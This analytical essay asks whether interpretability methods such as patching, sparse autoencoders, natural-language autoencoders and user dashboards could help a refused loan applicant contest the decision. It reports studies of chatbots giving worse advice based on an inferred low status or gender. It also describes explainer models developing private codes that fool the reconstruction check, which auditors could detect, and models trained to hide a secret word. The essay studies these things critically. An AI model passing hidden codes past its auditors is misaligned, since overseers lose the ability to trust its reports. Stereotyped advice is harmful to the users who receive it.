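A high sufficiency score is meant to show that the cited heads are enough to produce the answer, and a high comprehensiveness score is meant to show that the model can't produce it without them. The six heads scored 100% on sufficiency but only 22% on comprehensiveness. With all six switched off, the difference would still be about 2.6, and the model would give Mary about 14 times the probability of John. Mahale concludes that other heads act as backups.

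The perfect sufficiency score is less impressive than it sounds. Mahale reports exactly 100% for all 50 sentences, although the same six heads have a combined patching effect of only 61.4%. The patching effect is a share of the whole swing from −3.53 to 3.36, which is 6.89, while sufficiency divides by 3.36 alone. Since 61.4% of 6.89 is about 4.2, the six heads would score well over 100% unless the score is capped. Mahale doesn't mention a cap, but one would explain the identical scores. A more direct test would switch off the other 138 heads and check whether the model still answers "Mary".

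Comparing the six heads with other choices raises a bigger problem.

| Heads cited | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six found by patching | 100% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| Chosen by their attention patterns | 16.7% | 26.6% | 20.6% |
| Six chosen at random | 46.7% | 28.8% | 35.6% |

Mahale emphasises that patching beat the attention method by 75% on the combined score. But randomly chosen heads scored almost as well as those chosen by patching, and switching off the random heads damaged the prediction more. The combined score therefore can't be used to tell a researched explanation from an arbitrary one.

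Completeness also varied from sentence to sentence. Comprehensiveness was below 15% for about a third of the sentences and was unrelated to the model's confidence. A borrower therefore couldn't assume that a confident refusal comes with a complete explanation.

Suppose a loan applicant suspects that the lender's network penalises her neighbourhood. The lender switches off the part that responds to addresses, gets the same refusal, and says that this proves her wrong. But another part of the network may have taken over as a backup. Hu and colleagues note that how much other parts compensate differs between inputs, so a test on somebody else's file wouldn't settle the question either. What-if access would give her better evidence, because she could change the address in her file without altering the model.

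### A 99% score for sentences nobody read

Mahale turned the findings into sentences in two ways. The first filled in a template with the attention heads and the predicted word. The second gave a language model the names of the heads, their attention percentages and GPT-2's confidence. For the sentence about the drink, the language model wrote that GPT-2 predicts "Mary" because head L9H9 gives that name 66.5% of its attention and "John" only 7.0%.

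Each sentence was then scored for "quality" on a five-point checklist. The last column here shows the same checklist applied to an ordinary sentence that a reader without training could follow.

| Does the sentence include… | Template | Language model | "John is giving the drink, so Mary must be getting it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| specific heads? | Yes | Yes | No |
| attention percentages? | No | Yes | No |
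| the predicted word? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the name of the person receiving? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the name of the person giving? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 60% | 100% | 60% |

Over 30 sentences, the language model averaged 99% on the checklist and the templates 60%. Two of the checklist's five points reward the same word, because GPT-2 always predicted the person receiving. No point depends on whether a reader understands the explanation, and a lay reader would probably understand it better without the head numbers and percentages that earn two of the points. The checklist also can't detect a false explanation. The ordinary sentence describes how a person would reason and scores as well as the templates, though nothing in Mahale's data shows that GPT-2 reasons that way.

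The language model's sentence is also less well supported than the table of heads. It gives one head as the reason, although that head had an effect of only 17.4%. It offers attention percentages as evidence, but Mahale's own comparison shows that attention is a poor guide to what causes a prediction. The sentence also omits the patching result, which is the causal evidence.

Mahale lists the lack of human evaluation as a limitation, though researchers have tested a few other tools with people, including a system called ELIA. Mahale also recommends reporting comprehensiveness with every explanation, since people might otherwise trust explanations too much. A lender that followed this advice might have to write, "These six parts of our model produced your refusal, but it would probably have refused you without them." This statement would be honest, but the applicant could do very little with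 it.

### Labelled features and traced circuits

In larger models, a single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so it is hard to explain the model by describing each one. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned set. The training rewards the network for reproducing the activation accurately and doesn't require the features to mean anything to people. A person or a language model then names each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

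The usual check on a feature's name is how well it predicts where the feature will be active in other texts (Šekrst and Geld, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*). A wrong name can pass if it describes something that usually occurs with the real trigger. If most applicants who make many small cash withdrawals are short of money, "signs of money trouble" and "many small cash withdrawals" will predict almost the same activations. An applicant can check only the second name, using her bank statement.

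Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their attribution graph, a diagram of the connections between features, suggested that a "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and inserted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the "Texas" feature to reach its answer, because the experiment could have shown otherwise. But each graph takes a lot of human work, and a lender that refuses thousands of people could hardly do this for every refusal.

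The features in the graph belonged to a replacement network that imitates the original model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested how stable such features are in five families of models. They reworded sentences without changing the meaning and compared the 20 most active features before and after. When a language model did the rewording, only about 5 to 14 of the 20 remained on average, depending on the model tested. In their illustration, the features for one sentence concern growing a pathogen, but they concern workplace culture after a word is replaced with a synonym.

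The replacement network is only part of the cause. Changing a single word changed GPT-2's own prediction of the next word for 21% of sentences, so some of the features changed because the model's behaviour did. Ladner and Althoff also calculated guaranteed limits on how far a replacement network can differ from the original when someone rewords a sentence. Retraining one replacement network with these limits in mind reduced the possible gap by about 90%, but they could still guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features. Two borrowers with identical finances but differently worded covering notes might therefore receive different explanations for the same refusal.

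### Describing activations in ordinary English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, developed at Anthropic, in which a model writes the description directly, without using labels. The method uses two modified copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those passages alone. Both are first trained on summaries of the original texts written by another Claude model. In the main stage of training, the verbaliser is rewarded when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

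The researchers measure success as

variance explained = 1 − (rebuilding error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means no better than guessing the average, and 1 means a perfect copy. The pair typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after the main training.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit before the model had written its own line. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced the output.

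But the descriptions in the same test also mentioned text that didn't exist, such as the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". A description of a passage on Korean history included a historical source that wasn't in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several neighbouring words. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even though the reconstructions improved.

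The researchers therefore read descriptions for their themes. Anthropic's announcement for the general public, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), adds that staff try to confirm findings by other methods before fully trusting them. It also notes that a reader can catch an invented quotation by checking the original text, but claims about the model's reasoning are harder to verify.

The refused applicant needs the specific details more than the general themes. Describing her as "a borrower with high card debt" would roughly match the lender's record, but her appeal depends on the exact figure of 30%, and these descriptions tend to contain made-up details of that kind.

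A description also covers only one layer of the network at one word and doesn't show how the model got from there to its answer, so even a correct description isn't a full account of why the model refused someone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the verbaliser a black box that could infer things the activation doesn't contain.

### What a good reconstruction proves

In its announcement, Anthropic calls an explanation good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction of the activation. Šekrst and Geld object that an accurate reconstruction shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation. Text can do that without describing the activation, just as a loan reference number identifies an applicant's file without describing anything in it.

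Slava Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, reached a similar view. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this as evidence that the round trip worked, but not that the descriptions were good.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims from a publicly released autoencoder's descriptions, changed each to a false alternative and ran the reconstructor again. The reconstruction became clearly worse for only about 2% of the claims. The test misses many claims that matter, so 2% is a minimum. Still, paraphrasing the descriptions did little harm, while masking their main words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the gist of the descriptions.

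In small artificial models whose contents Dingeto knew exactly, the verbaliser and reconstructor also developed private codes. For example, a verbaliser might write "lives in the north" whenever card use is high, and the reconstructor might learn that the phrase means high card use. The reconstruction would then be accurate even though the sentence misdescribed the model's internals, and an applicant who did live in the north would have no reason to doubt it. A second reconstructor that had never trained with the verbaliser could make little use of these codes, so auditors could use one to detect them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes when they paraphrased descriptions or translated them into French. But "lives in the north" would mean the same in French, so a code of this kind could survive their test.

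There is also evidence that the descriptions contain real information. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on models that researchers had trained to hide a secret word, such as "moon" or "ship". The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. Models with different secrets received the same message, so the verbaliser can't have guessed the word from it.

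Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess a writer's age group or native language, or the period of a book. With almost every wording of the question, the model guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. A lender's network might similarly detect from a covering note that English isn't the applicant's first language, and a regulator could use such descriptions to find out whether it had. But as Hu and colleagues emphasise, a network can contain information that doesn't affect its output, so the regulator would still have to change the note and see whether the decision changed.

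The method is less good at predicting what a model would have done if its input had been different. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed, then tested whether the descriptions could predict this. The predictions stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They also cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several ways of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edited prompt would change a model's behaviour.

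The refused applicant asked this type of question, whether she would have got the loan with card use of 10%, and what-if access would answer it directly.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by having a language model reward true statements and penalise false ones. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they limited it to a short final stage. The method works only on claims that the language model can check against the text, which excludes claims about the reasoning of the model being described.

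### Several correct accounts of one decision

More than one explanation of how a network works can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. With only two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, meaning every set of connected parts that might produce the answers. They found 85 circuits that each reproduced the network's answers perfectly. On average, each circuit could implement about 536 different sequences of logical steps, giving more than 45,000 possible explanations.

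They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate procedures and looking for parts of the network that behaved like them. Both procedures fitted the network, in a total of 159 ways. When they repeated the experiment with other networks, none had just one circuit interpretation, and larger networks had more.

This could matter in an appeal. Suppose a lender's network refuses people when exactly one of two documents, the application form and the bank statement, mentions an overdraft. Two accounts of its steps would predict every decision correctly:

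| | Steps inside the network | What the applicant might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Account A | Check whether the statement shows an overdraft that the form omits, then check the reverse, and refuse if either is true | The lender thinks I hid an overdraft |
| Account B | Check whether either document mentions an overdraft, then whether both do, and refuse if only the first is true | My documents don't match |

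An applicant who forgot to mention her overdraft could object to Account A as an unfounded accusation of dishonesty. The lender could reply with Account B, which fits the evidence just as well and does not imply dishonesty. If only the lender can access the network, it can also choose which account to show her, much as it could choose a harmless counterfactual.

Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks were tiny and that large language models may behave differently, but they think anyone who believes the problem disappears with size should have to show it. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits. However, networks that had to learn several tasks at once had fewer possible explanations. Hu and colleagues cite research in which the overall procedure stayed much the same across training and model size while the parts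 that carried it out changed. A description of the procedure may therefore be more reliable than one that names particular heads or features.

Méloux and colleagues also ask whether a single account is necessary. It may not be for someone who only wants to predict or control a model. Accounts A and B both imply that the applicant would have got the loan if she had mentioned the overdraft on her form, so either would be enough for her next application. The choice between them matters when she objects to the reasoning itself, for example in a complaint about discrimination or an unfair accusation. An expert acting for her could then ask the lender to rely only on claims that every valid account shares, such as that the refusal depended on a mismatch between the two documents.

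## Showing a model's internals to non-specialists

Most people refused a loan have no expert to question the lender's account of its neural network. Some researchers have tried to remove the need for an expert by building displays that show ordinary users what is happening inside a model. The three main studies of these displays involve chatbots rather than decisions about people, but they are the closest evidence on whether borrowers could use an explanation of a model's internals themselves.

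### A chatbot's picture of its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built TalkTuner, a chat window with a panel beside it. The panel shows the age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status that the software infers for the user, with a confidence percentage for each. They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model, because they needed access to its activations.

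They had language models write 13,900 conversations in which an imaginary user had a known trait, such as being over 64. To the end of each conversation they added the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", and trained a linear probe on the activations at that point. A linear probe is a weighted sum, much like the lender's formula:

probability of the trait = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀a₅₁₂₀)

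Here the a's are the 5,120 activations at one layer, the w's are weights learned from the conversations, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. On conversations not used in training, the best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

Users could also change the readings. If a user pinned her gender to "male", the software added a multiple of another probe's weights to the model's activations, and the chatbot answered again. Chen and colleagues tried this on 30 questions for each trait, and 93% to 100% of the time GPT-4 could tell from the answers which value they had set. In one test, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, then ruled out direct flights after they set the user's status to low.

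Nineteen people then asked the chatbot for help with a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They did one task with an ordinary chat window, one with the panel, and one with the panel and its controls. All 19 had a degree, nine of them a doctorate, and most had a background in science or technology.

After six turns of conversation, the panel was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Eight participants were surprised that the panel existed or that it was so accurate. But every participant had been to college, and at least 17 of them were in the panel's "adult" category (18 to 64). A panel that always showed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time. The 78% is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the panel would be with a more varied group.

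Over whole conversations, the panel's readings were correct 58.6% of the time for the 11 women and 70.4% for the 8 men. Chen and colleagues did not check its readings of socioeconomic status, probably the trait a lender would care about most, because they did not ask participants about it.

Participants used the controls to look for bias, and nearly half found some. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his status to low and got an eight-day trip. Three got more detailed answers by setting their gender to male. Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the panel had described them correctly, and finding stereotypes often lowered their trust. Participants could at least check the panel's description of them, but its accuracy was only a rough guide to how far to trust the chatbot, which can identify a user's gender correctly and still give her bad travel advice.

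The incident most relevant to a refused loan applicant involved a man to whom the chatbot kept recommending dresses. The panel showing the chatbot's inferences about him listed him as female, which was wrong but consistent with the chatbot's answers. Chen and colleagues saw several similar cases. A borrower would also want a lender to report accurately what it had inferred about her, even when the inference was mistaken.

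It is less certain that the panel reads something the model relies on. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, re-examined four well-known probing studies, including one claiming that models represent their users' demographics, to see how much of each result the input text alone could explain. Some of the claims held up, but the text largely explained others. A probe may therefore detect a user's age from her wording, whether or not the model uses her age. The controls provide better evidence, since changing the activations changed the answers. But they show the effect of forcing a trait to an extreme, not how much that trait affected the original answer. The readings and the controls also use different probes, so changing a trait isn't quite the same as correcting the reading on the screen.

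### Predicting a chatbot's character

The second study had a comparison group. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, recruited 80 Americans on Prolific to each create an emotional-support chatbot by writing a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot follows throughout a conversation. Before chatting, 42 of them saw a circular chart that predicted how empathetic, funny, honest or toxic their chatbot would be. The other 38 saw only definitions of these traits. Everybody could revise the prompt during ten minutes of chat.

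The predictions came from activations in a small open model. For empathy, the researchers collected the model's activations when it answered questions under compassionate instructions and again under detached ones. They then calculated

trait direction = average activations (compassionate) − average activations (detached)

score = (activations for the participant's prompt · trait direction) ÷ length of the trait direction

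The dot product multiplies the two lists of numbers item by item and adds the results, so the score is high when the prompt moves the model in the compassionate direction. The researchers then rescaled each score so that 1 was the highest value they could get from prompts written to be extreme.

Before anyone saw the chart, participants predicted their chatbot's character on eight scales from 0 to 10, such as sycophantic (telling users what they want to hear) to honest. The researchers treated the two ends of each scale as separate traits and could analyse 15 of them. Participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of those traits. They expected more empathy, honesty and humour than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy.

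Karny and colleagues conclude that people can't anticipate how a chatbot will behave and need tools like theirs. The comparison is weak support for this, because the scores are themselves predictions. The researchers checked the scores against sample prompts that another model had written to express a trait at levels from 1 to 5, not against how participants' chatbots behaved. The scores followed the intended level closely for empathy but poorly for hallucination, and shorter prompts got stronger scores than longer ones with the same meaning.

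The participants' scale also doesn't match the chart's scale well. One step from the middle of a participant's scale counted as 20% of the maximum, and the researchers accept that this may have made people's predictions look too extreme. On all 15 traits, participants who predicted more of a trait tended to get a higher score for it. So they may have understood the effects of their prompts fairly well, and their predictions may have differed from the chart mainly because of its units.

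The experiment recorded what people did and how they felt. Nobody repeated the predictions after seeing the chart, so it can't show whether the chart improved the predictions.

| | With the chart | Without | Chance of a gap this large if the chart had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written | 1.64 | 1.58 | 78% |
| Messages sent | 8.19 | 9.13 | 45% |
| Reached the character they wanted (1–7) | 6.21 | 5.97 | 32% |
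| Trust after chatting (1–7) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 4% |

The two groups' finished chatbots had similar personalities. People who saw the chart were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour, harmful or not.

Karny and colleagues report that the chart significantly increased trust, but they also measured trust beforehand, and the change did not differ clearly between the groups (a difference that large would arise by chance 44% of the time). The group that later saw the chart already trusted its chatbots slightly more. If people's earlier ratings varied about as much as their later ones, the gap between the groups was roughly 0.3 points before and 0.47 after. Trust after chatting was also the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons to pass the usual 5% test. The chart may have raised trust a little, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did.

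Participants still liked the chart, rating its helpfulness at 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again at 6.05. It gave a useful warning to one participant who had asked for truth and honesty, showing that these scored low before the chatbot gave them false information. But participants wrote fewer than two prompts on average, so the chart had little opportunity to change what they made. The researchers suggest that a harder task or longer use might reveal a benefit.

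### Near-perfect scores from computer science students

The third system, ELIA, is for people who want to understand a language model in general. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) describes a web application with three pages about OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights. One page has a heat map of how much each input word influenced each output word. Another compares the user's prompt with known types of task, and the third has a graph of the features that lead from the prompt to the answer. On every page, a second model uses the charts to generate an explanation in ordinary language.

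Eighteen computer science undergraduates used ELIA for about an hour and answered three multiple-choice questions on each page. Those with the least experience of language models averaged 0.95, those with some experience 0.98, and the experts 1.00. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant. Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that ELIA reduced barriers for beginners.

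With nine questions, a score of 0.95 means that the average novice got about half a question wrong. The test was too easy to separate people who understood a great deal from people who understood a little. Nobody answered the questions without the explanations, so nobody knows how large the gap would have been otherwise. Two very different situations would produce the same results (the figures without explanations are invented):

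| | Novices | Experts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With explanations, as observed | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Without explanations, if the questions were easy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Without explanations, if ELIA made the difference | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.35 |

The sample was also too small to rule out a link between experience and score. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be statistically significant. An 80% chance of detecting a real correlation of 0.30 would have required about 85 people.

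Even the novices were studying computer science, and users often relied on the researcher in the room for context, so the researcher's help may explain some of the high scores. Students found the heat map the hardest part to use, rating it 3 out of 5 for ease. The heat map is a feature attribution for text, which makes it the part most like what a lender might send a borrower.

ELIA checks its explanations by splitting them into claims and comparing these with the underlying data. Between 87% and 100% of the claims passed, depending on the type of explanation. But for some general claims, a model judges only whether they are plausible. One claim about the early layers passed because it agreed with "a well-established general principle". By that standard, a letter blaming a refusal on high credit card use could pass because lenders generally object to high card use, even if it did not affect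 the decision on this applicant.

### Newer studies and the missing refusal

Later interfaces haven't necessarily reached a wider audience. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a tool for exploring the features inside language models. Its 12 test users were computer science students who had already taken part in research on these models.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary users, but its software did not examine a model's internals. The software used a language model to draw inferences from 18 people's ChatGPT histories and linked each inference to the messages behind it. For instance, it might infer from a request for help with a sick-leave note that the user feels pressure to work while ill. Participants judged 215 such inferences and were more often curious than upset.

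Most participants found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable, either because it was wrong or because they didn't want the system to know it. Some wanted to correct or delete the wrong ones. Others would keep a correct inference but limit who could use it, and they were less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using it than with the chatbot's provider using it. Monteiro and colleagues did not ask about lenders, but people might object even more to an inference that could lead to them being refused a loan.

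None of these studies involved an adverse decision, a person who had received one, or an appeal. TalkTuner came closest, because a wrong inference could give participants worse advice. But they could correct the inference with one click and see a new answer, and they risked nothing by being wrong. A lender would not let a borrower change her own status in its model. She would have to persuade somebody that the reading was false and that it mattered, and none of the studies tested either skill.

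### What a refused person could act on

Suppose the lender's researchers find that weakening the pattern labelled "signs of money trouble" raises the refused applicant's score from 53 to 61. They could explain this finding to her in several ways.

| What the lender tells her | What she could do with it |
|---|---|
| A group of units in layer 14 lowered your score by 8 points | Nothing, because she can't know what the group should have contributed |
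| Our model read your file as showing signs of money trouble | Dispute the reading with evidence about her finances |
| It did so partly because of a run of small cash withdrawals | Explain that she takes out cash every week to pay her father's carer |
| Without this reading, you would have scored 61 and we would have approved you | Argue that a false reading decided the outcome, and ask for a reversal |

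An inferred trait, like a recorded figure, can be true or false of her, and she is well placed to know which. She can therefore object to an error in it, as she could to a wrong figure for card use. But a component's contribution has no correct value for her to compare it with. Knowing that a component contributed exactly eight points gives her no reason to think it should have contributed three.

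However, some traits are much easier to dispute than others. She can prove her age with a passport and her card use with a statement, but no document proves that a person isn't in money trouble. She can't disprove that label if the lender can't define it. The lender would at least have to show her which parts of her file activated the pattern, much as Monteiro's software linked each inference to particular messages.

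A correct inference can also give her grounds for complaint. If the network had inferred her ethnicity from her covering note, she would argue that the lender had no right to use it, and she would need the same evidence that the inference had changed the result.

Somebody with access to the network has to produce that evidence and test it on her own file, because other parts of the network can compensate for a damped pattern by different amounts for different people. The tester should also damp other patterns, chosen at random, by a similar amount. If these changes often move her score by nine or ten points in either direction, a rise of eight is not evidence that the "money trouble" pattern is special. ELIA's developers ran this kind of comparison and found that switching off the features and paths they had identified changed the model's output far more than switching off random ones.

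The tester should then check what else the pattern responds to. This one also responds to card use, so damping it removes that effect too, and the lender could reply that it was entitled to mark her down for her card use. Removing the cash withdrawals from the bank statement and rescoring the application would separate the two effects. If her score rose only to 57, the withdrawals alone did not cause the refusal, and her explanation about the carer would not be enough to reverse it.

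This process turns a technical finding into something that a reviewer can accept or reject. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging research on a model's internals by how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. They give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of a finding that isn't specific or legible enough for a developer trying to fix a fault, and a borrower could do even less with it. The last line of the table above does better on both counts, if somebody has run the test.

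### Rerunning the system instead

The test with the withdrawals removed needs no access to the network's activations, so anyone who can submit a changed application can run it. Freiesleben and colleagues call this kind of access "what-if access". The test also takes far fewer resources than TalkTuner's approach, which required thousands of conversations to train the probes and a model whose internals the researchers could change.

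Simpler methods often do well in other comparisons too. Orgad and colleagues report that, in one benchmark, rewriting a model's instructions or retraining it often controlled its behaviour better than changing its internals. TalkTuner's users could have typed "I'm a man" instead of using the button. Five of them compared the two themselves and preferred the button because it saved typing.

Rerunning the network is usually enough when the suspected cause is a separate fact that someone can edit, such as age, address or card use. If the applicant corrects her card use from 30% to 10% and the network approves her, it makes no practical difference which units were involved.

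Changing an application to see what affected the decision works less well when the model infers something from a whole document. Suppose the applicant thinks the network marked her down because her covering note reveals that English isn't her first language. Her adviser could rewrite the note in fluent English, but the new version might also be longer, clearer or more confident. Damping the network's internal representation of her first language would leave the note unchanged.

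That method has a similar weakness, because changing one trait inside a network may change others. Chen and colleagues list their assumption that the four traits were independent as a limitation. The two tests are therefore most useful together. If the rewritten note scores 62 and the damped reading gives 61, each result makes the other more believable. If the scores are 54 and 61, at least one test changed something the adviser didn't intend to change.

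To use reruns, an applicant also has to know what to change, and with a limited number of questions she might never try removing the cash withdrawals. Even an imperfect list of what the network had inferred about her would suggest where to start, and she could use her questions to check it. This may be the best use of a mechanistic account in an individual appeal, because if the account were wrong, she would waste a question or two but not lose the whole case.

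Regulators have a further reason to look inside a model. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note that the same behaviour can come from many different procedures. Changing an applicant's address might not change her result, even though the network would penalise the same address for an applicant with a lower income. Rerunning the model with changed inputs reveals only the effects of the combinations somebody tries, and a finding about the internals could direct a regulator to others. But Williams and colleagues also think it is misleading to treat behavioural and mechanistic research as opposites, because researchers need behaviour to decide what to explain and to test their explanations.

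If the system is a chatbot whose answers vary from one run to the next, a single rerun proves little, because the applicant could get a different answer with nothing changed. Chen and colleagues turned this randomness off in their tests. A lender would have to do the same, or run each version many times and compare the approval rates.

A lender's access to the model may determine which explanation method it can use. Most techniques for studying internals need the model's weights and activations, as Orgad and colleagues point out, and a lender that buys scores from an outside company may have neither. It could still submit an altered application and report the new score.

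### Who the explanations are for

Chen and colleagues believe that interpretability can make neural networks safer and more effective only if lay users, as well as experts, have access to it. They don't expect their panel to be perfect, and compare it with early fuel gauges in cars, which swung wildly as the car moved but still helped drivers tell whether they had any fuel. The comparison suits a chatbot, whose user can ignore a bad reading. It suits loan decisions less well, because a borrower who trusts a bad reading might base her only appeal on it.

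Karny and colleagues imagine a standard label for chatbots, like nutrition labels on food, that people would learn to read over time. They also argue that transparency can be worthwhile even when it doesn't give people control, because it supports informed consent. That is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, but informed consent does very little for someone refused a loan, because the lender has already used the model on her and she wants a different result.

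Williams and colleagues see mechanistic interpretability mainly as a science. They separate explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, and put the field in the second group because it involves proposing hypotheses, testing them and refining theories. This describes the field's current work and doesn't rule out other uses. They also argue that there may be no single correct way to divide a network into parts, and that the best choice depends on the purpose. Contesting a decision could be one such purpose, and it might call for dividing the network into broad traits that people can check rather than individual attention heads.

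Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that explanations of a model's internals can be both accurate and short. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture how the model behaves, they argue, the model probably didn't need to be so large. They also mention a Google DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. Researchers spent months studying how it did one task, and their explanation became less accurate when the task's format changed slightly.

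This is a strong objection to explaining a whole model to the public, but a weaker one to explaining a single decision, which doesn't require compressing the model. "Without this reading, you would have scored 61" is short and can be true however complicated the network is. Hendrycks and Hiscott also recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons rather than individual components. TalkTuner and *Neural Transparency* both do this, so the objection applies less to them than to ELIA's graphs.

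Their point about unusual cases is harder to answer. A short explanation describes the general pattern and leaves out the exceptions, and people whom a model wrongly refuses are often exceptions. For most borrowers, a run of small cash withdrawals may well be a sign of money trouble, so the label would be a fair summary. But it would be wrong about a woman who pays her carer in cash, and only she could point that out.

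Orgad and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They want researchers to name who will use a finding and test whether it helps them. At a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8% of submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. The users Orgad and colleagues describe include developers, engineers, clinicians and policymakers, all of whom have some training or authority that a refused borrower lacks. Her case worker would fit the list better. They write that a radiologist needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically relevant features, rather than which pixels activated. The case worker likewise needs to know whether the refusal depended on the cash withdrawals, and can then ask the borrower what they were for.
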